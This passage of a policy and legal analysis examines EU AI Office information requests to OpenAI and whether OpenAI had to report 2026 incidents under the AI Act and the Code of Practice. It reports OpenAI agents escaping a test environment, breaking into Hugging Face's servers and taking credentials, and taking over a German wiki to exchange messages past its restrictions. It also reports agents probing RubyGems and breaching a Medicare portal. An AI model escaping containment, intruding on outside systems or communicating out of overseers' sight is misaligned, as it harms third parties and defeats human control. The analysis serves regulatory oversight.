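The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mätzler writes that they were less simple than the title suggests. The Office now expected providers to have checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk, drafted their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Christoph explains that incomplete or misleading answers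 can lead to a fine.

The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). One strand covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and transparency. Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, later said the topics included security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

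These topics overlap with the parts of OpenAI's public framework that lack detail or firm commitments. OpenAI promises sandboxing without describing how it tests the sandbox, and it leaves outside evaluation optional. It relies on monitoring after release to control manipulation but publishes no measure of how well that monitoring works.

### When OpenAI received a request

At first, the Commission didn't name any recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the requests didn't cover every provider because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some. KIberblick, citing the news agency Agence Europe, added that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. This suggested that OpenAI, which was in contact, might not have received a request.

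In an October interview with the German news agency dpa, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported this on 9 October, and Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) gave a fuller account. When Virkkunen spoke about the requests in Dublin on 14 October, she did not name the companies.

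The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of the report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission does not appear to have publicly confirmed this reason for the requests.

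The date of the AI Office's request to OpenAI is uncertain. Inside IT connects Virkkunen's remarks to the wider group of more than 30 requests, which would point to August. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, gives October as the date of the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. October fits better with earlier reports that the Office began mainly with companies it wasn't already talking to. OpenAI may also have received more than one request.

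### The Scientific Panel and the follow-up questions

On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel. According to the Commission, the agenda covered incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor models effectively, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which retells the Euronews report, the experts warned that leading labs were building ever more powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices. They were also concerned that many incidents might go unreported and that more capable models tended to drift further from their intended goals. The account describes these as industry trends and doesn't attribute a specific failing to OpenAI. The Commission's description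 of the meeting mentions a discussion but no formal alert about a model.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It asked about the changes to their safety practices, how many incidents there had been, and where they had affected the EU, according to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor, a subject on the panel's agenda a month earlier.

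### Whether there is a formal investigation

A request for information is neither a finding that a company broke the law nor the opening of formal proceedings. The press has used "investigation" more loosely, as Euronews did in October, when the only confirmed step was the requests. The Commission's public language had already toughened by then. According to KIberblick, Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and noted that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

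On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Its unnamed sources said proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc. They also said the Commission had wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether these had affected EU-based organisations. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models still in testing.

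A Commission spokesperson gave a narrower description, telling Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from both companies. This confirms that OpenAI has replied, but neither its reply nor the deadline it was given appears to be public. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's request for comment. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI.

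## Which incidents OpenAI reported to the AI Office, and whether it had to

The AI Office questioned OpenAI after several incidents in which the company's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of the limits OpenAI had set. Three of these became public between July and September 2026. OpenAI reported the most serious one, the breach of Hugging Face. It did not report its agents' activity on RubyGems, a software registry, and press accounts conflict on whether it reported their takeover of a German wiki. Lawyers disagree about what the reporting duty covers.

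### The reporting duty

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". It doesn't set a deadline in days, though separate rules in the Act do so for incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

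- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Hacking isn't on the Act's list, so a break-in counts as a serious incident only if it causes one of the four harms. However, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the Commission's non-binding guidelines do treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

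The Code of Practice is more specific. Its safety and security chapter sets a deadline for the first report according to the type of harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
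| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must update its report at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

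The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, and its fields match the information the Code requires, including the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the provider's response. The Commission wants providers to keep records before anything goes wrong because, by the time they notice an incident, they may have lost or overwritten the evidence of what led to it, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

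Unlike the Act, the Code names cybersecurity breaches as reportable. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. A signatory must consider near misses when it identifies risks, and must reassess its safety framework if they suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable, but a near miss alone doesn't require a report. Signatories also agree that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it easier to report a borderline case.

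At first, OpenAI published little about how it would meet these commitments. In a November 2025 assessment, before the Frontier Governance Framework appeared, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at the company.

### Three incidents in 2026

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July | Spring | May |
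| Who discovered it | Hugging Face | Outside researchers | Outside researchers |
| When OpenAI knew | 20 July | Weeks before 5 September | Not public |
| When it became public | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Researchers' report on 4 September | Researchers' report on 11 September |
| Report to the AI Office | Yes | Accounts conflict | No |

During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it went to law enforcement and then published a disclosure on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face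 the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

**The German wiki.** OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a site for German-speaking programmers, and used it to exchange messages. They left some 17,000 to 18,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective uncovered the activity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, the day after their report, and acknowledged that it had not disclosed it publicly. The company had stayed quiet about it for weeks, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). It isn't clear how OpenAI's leaders first learned of the incident.

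Independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted **RubyGems**, a registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI says its agents used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. The lack of a report would breach the Act only if the episode was a serious incident.

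### Whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident

The conflicting accounts stem from remarks that Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, made on 7 September. Asked about the wiki, Regnier said that the EU was "fully aware of the incident" and added, "We have indeed received an incident report." Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, quotes both remarks. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), based on the Belga news agency, says the report came from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which relies on Reuters, also describes it as a report on the wiki.

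Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki one. It linked this claim to its earlier story about Regnier's warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". Reuters also quoted that phrase, so the news organisations probably heard the same remarks and understood them differently. Regnier doesn't name the reported incident in any of the quotes, and the Commission already had OpenAI's report on Hugging Face.

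The context favours the first reading, since Regnier was answering questions about the wiki. Several outlets also understood him that way, but they were all interpreting the same briefing, so they don't independently confirm it. Euractiv's account is later, and its reporter had just been in touch with the Commission about OpenAI's filings. The evidence doesn't settle which reading is right. It shows only that the Commission had received at least one incident report from OpenAI by 7 September.

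If OpenAI reported the wiki incident, it may have done so late or without having to. Regnier wouldn't disclose when the report arrived, according to The Next Web. Hennis, who assumes that OpenAI filed one, doubts that the incident meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and messages on a dormant wiki don't amount to serious harm to property. The Code's five-day deadline would apply only if the takeover was a serious cybersecurity breach. The agents got around restrictions that let them read the site but not write on it, but anyone could edit the wiki, and no one has shown that the agents stole or damaged anything.

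### The Hugging Face breach under the Code's tests

The breach is the best case for showing how the rules apply because most of its dates are known. The first step is to identify the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | No |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | No sign of a serious and irreversible disruption |
| Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Possible if the agents took personal data, but no public finding of this |
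| Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable for the compromised systems, but no public estimate of the damage |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (Code only) | Yes |

Only the last category clearly fits, so the Code's reporting deadline was five days. OpenAI says agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login credentials and "limited private data".

OpenAI became aware on 20 July, when it connected its models to the breach, so the first report was due by 25 July. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, which the agents had also compromised. If that compromise was itself a serious breach, a report on it was due by 24 July.

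Earlier warning signs probably don't move these dates, because they came before the agents reached Hugging Face. One OpenAI team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, and the company opened a security incident on 5 July. These events show how much the deadline depends on a company's internal communication, since a provider that is slow to understand its own models' behaviour gets a later deadline. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know the significance of what the other team had seen.

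OpenAI's filing date isn't public, so it can't be compared with the deadline. According to Foo, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". For OpenAI, that would mean by 21 July, a day after it made the connection. A warning that early would easily satisfy "without undue delay" if it contained enough to count as a first report. The official expected more information from both companies, so OpenAI's reporting was still incomplete six days after the Code's deadline. This doesn't show that OpenAI missed the deadline, because the Code expects providers to add to their first report later.

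### Whether the Act covers models in testing

All of this assumes that the Act applies to the breach. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market. OpenAI attributes most of the breach to an internal research model that it never intended to release.

Küsters, a digital policy expert at the think tank cep, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. The paper argues that Article 2(8) exempts the test and that Article 55 applies only to models on the market. On this view, the law has a structural gap, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also supports this reading, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

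Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but it is unlikely to apply here. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, whereas OpenAI had planned a closed test and its models left the test environment.

The case for a duty to report is that a released model took part. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that OpenAI must report serious incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol because it is a product available in Europe. OpenAI's account confirms that Sol had a smaller role. Sol agents repeated part of the attack and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

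The exemption is a weak defence for Sol because it covers only testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI was already selling Sol. OpenAI could reply that it tested a version with reduced safeguards, which its customers don't use. But the Commission's guidelines count later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the test version and the product would be one model.

This argument depends on when Sol reached the EU market. DW reported in July that GPT-5.6 had launched "earlier this month", and the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. If Sol reached the EU market after the break-in, it too was unreleased at the time. A training-data summary would include the release date, but AIAL found no separate summary for Sol.

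The lifecycle rule might even cover the internal research model. OpenAI says this model is comparable in scale to Sol and was trained with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. If OpenAI built both models on the same pre-training run, the Commission could argue that they are legally one model, which was already on sale. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it did. If the research model had its own pre-training run, Küsters' reading looks right for that model.

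Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused none of the four listed harms. The case that OpenAI had to report it is therefore stronger under the Code, where OpenAI agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches, than under the Act alone. A signatory that ignored the Code's deadlines would still have to show that it had met Article 55 in another way.

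Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the same attack had involved only an unreleased model and not Sol, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting it.

The Commission has acted as though it has authority over the breach, asking about it, among other things, in its autumn information requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU says its existing rules are sufficient, while legal experts question how far they cover tests that go wrong. No court has ruled on the question.

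The wiki and RubyGems incidents, which both took place in the spring, raise the same problem, but it isn't public whether the agents ran on released models. If they did, OpenAI couldn't rely on the testing exemption, though it could still argue that neither incident was serious enough to report.

### OpenAI's reporting framework and its critics

OpenAI says the industry lacks a standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended. When it confirmed the wiki incident, it said it was past time to agree on one and promised a framework within weeks. Constantin (2026) found in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code's deadlines didn't fit this kind of event. OpenAI's argument is therefore reasonable for the wiki incident, where the agents misbehaved without causing obvious harm. It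 is much weaker for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, because the Code had covered such break-ins for a year.

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out which examples of misalignment the company will disclose, how it will investigate them and what each report will include. OpenAI released the framework with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

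The framework is voluntary, and publishing a report under it doesn't replace reporting to the AI Office. Such a report could help regulators by revealing incidents that fall below the legal threshold of a "serious incident". Euractiv says OpenAI reported only the Hugging Face incident, the gravest known case, and infers that the company may be reading that term narrowly. The inference would be weaker if OpenAI also reported the wiki incident.

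An incident in Australia shows why early reports matter. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The Code addresses this problem by requiring a first report within days and a fuller analysis later.

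Critics also want someone other than the developer to investigate incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that EU rules don't require independent investigations, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its models' behaviour, but it could have refused. GovAI found that the voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

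GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, and independent investigations of the most serious cases. These changes would remove most of the doubt about whether OpenAI had to report its three incidents, because the duty would no longer depend on whether a model was on the market or harm had occurred. But a company has to notice an incident before it can report it, and outsiders discovered all three. GovAI therefore also wants rules on which data developers must preserve and more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to the company running it.
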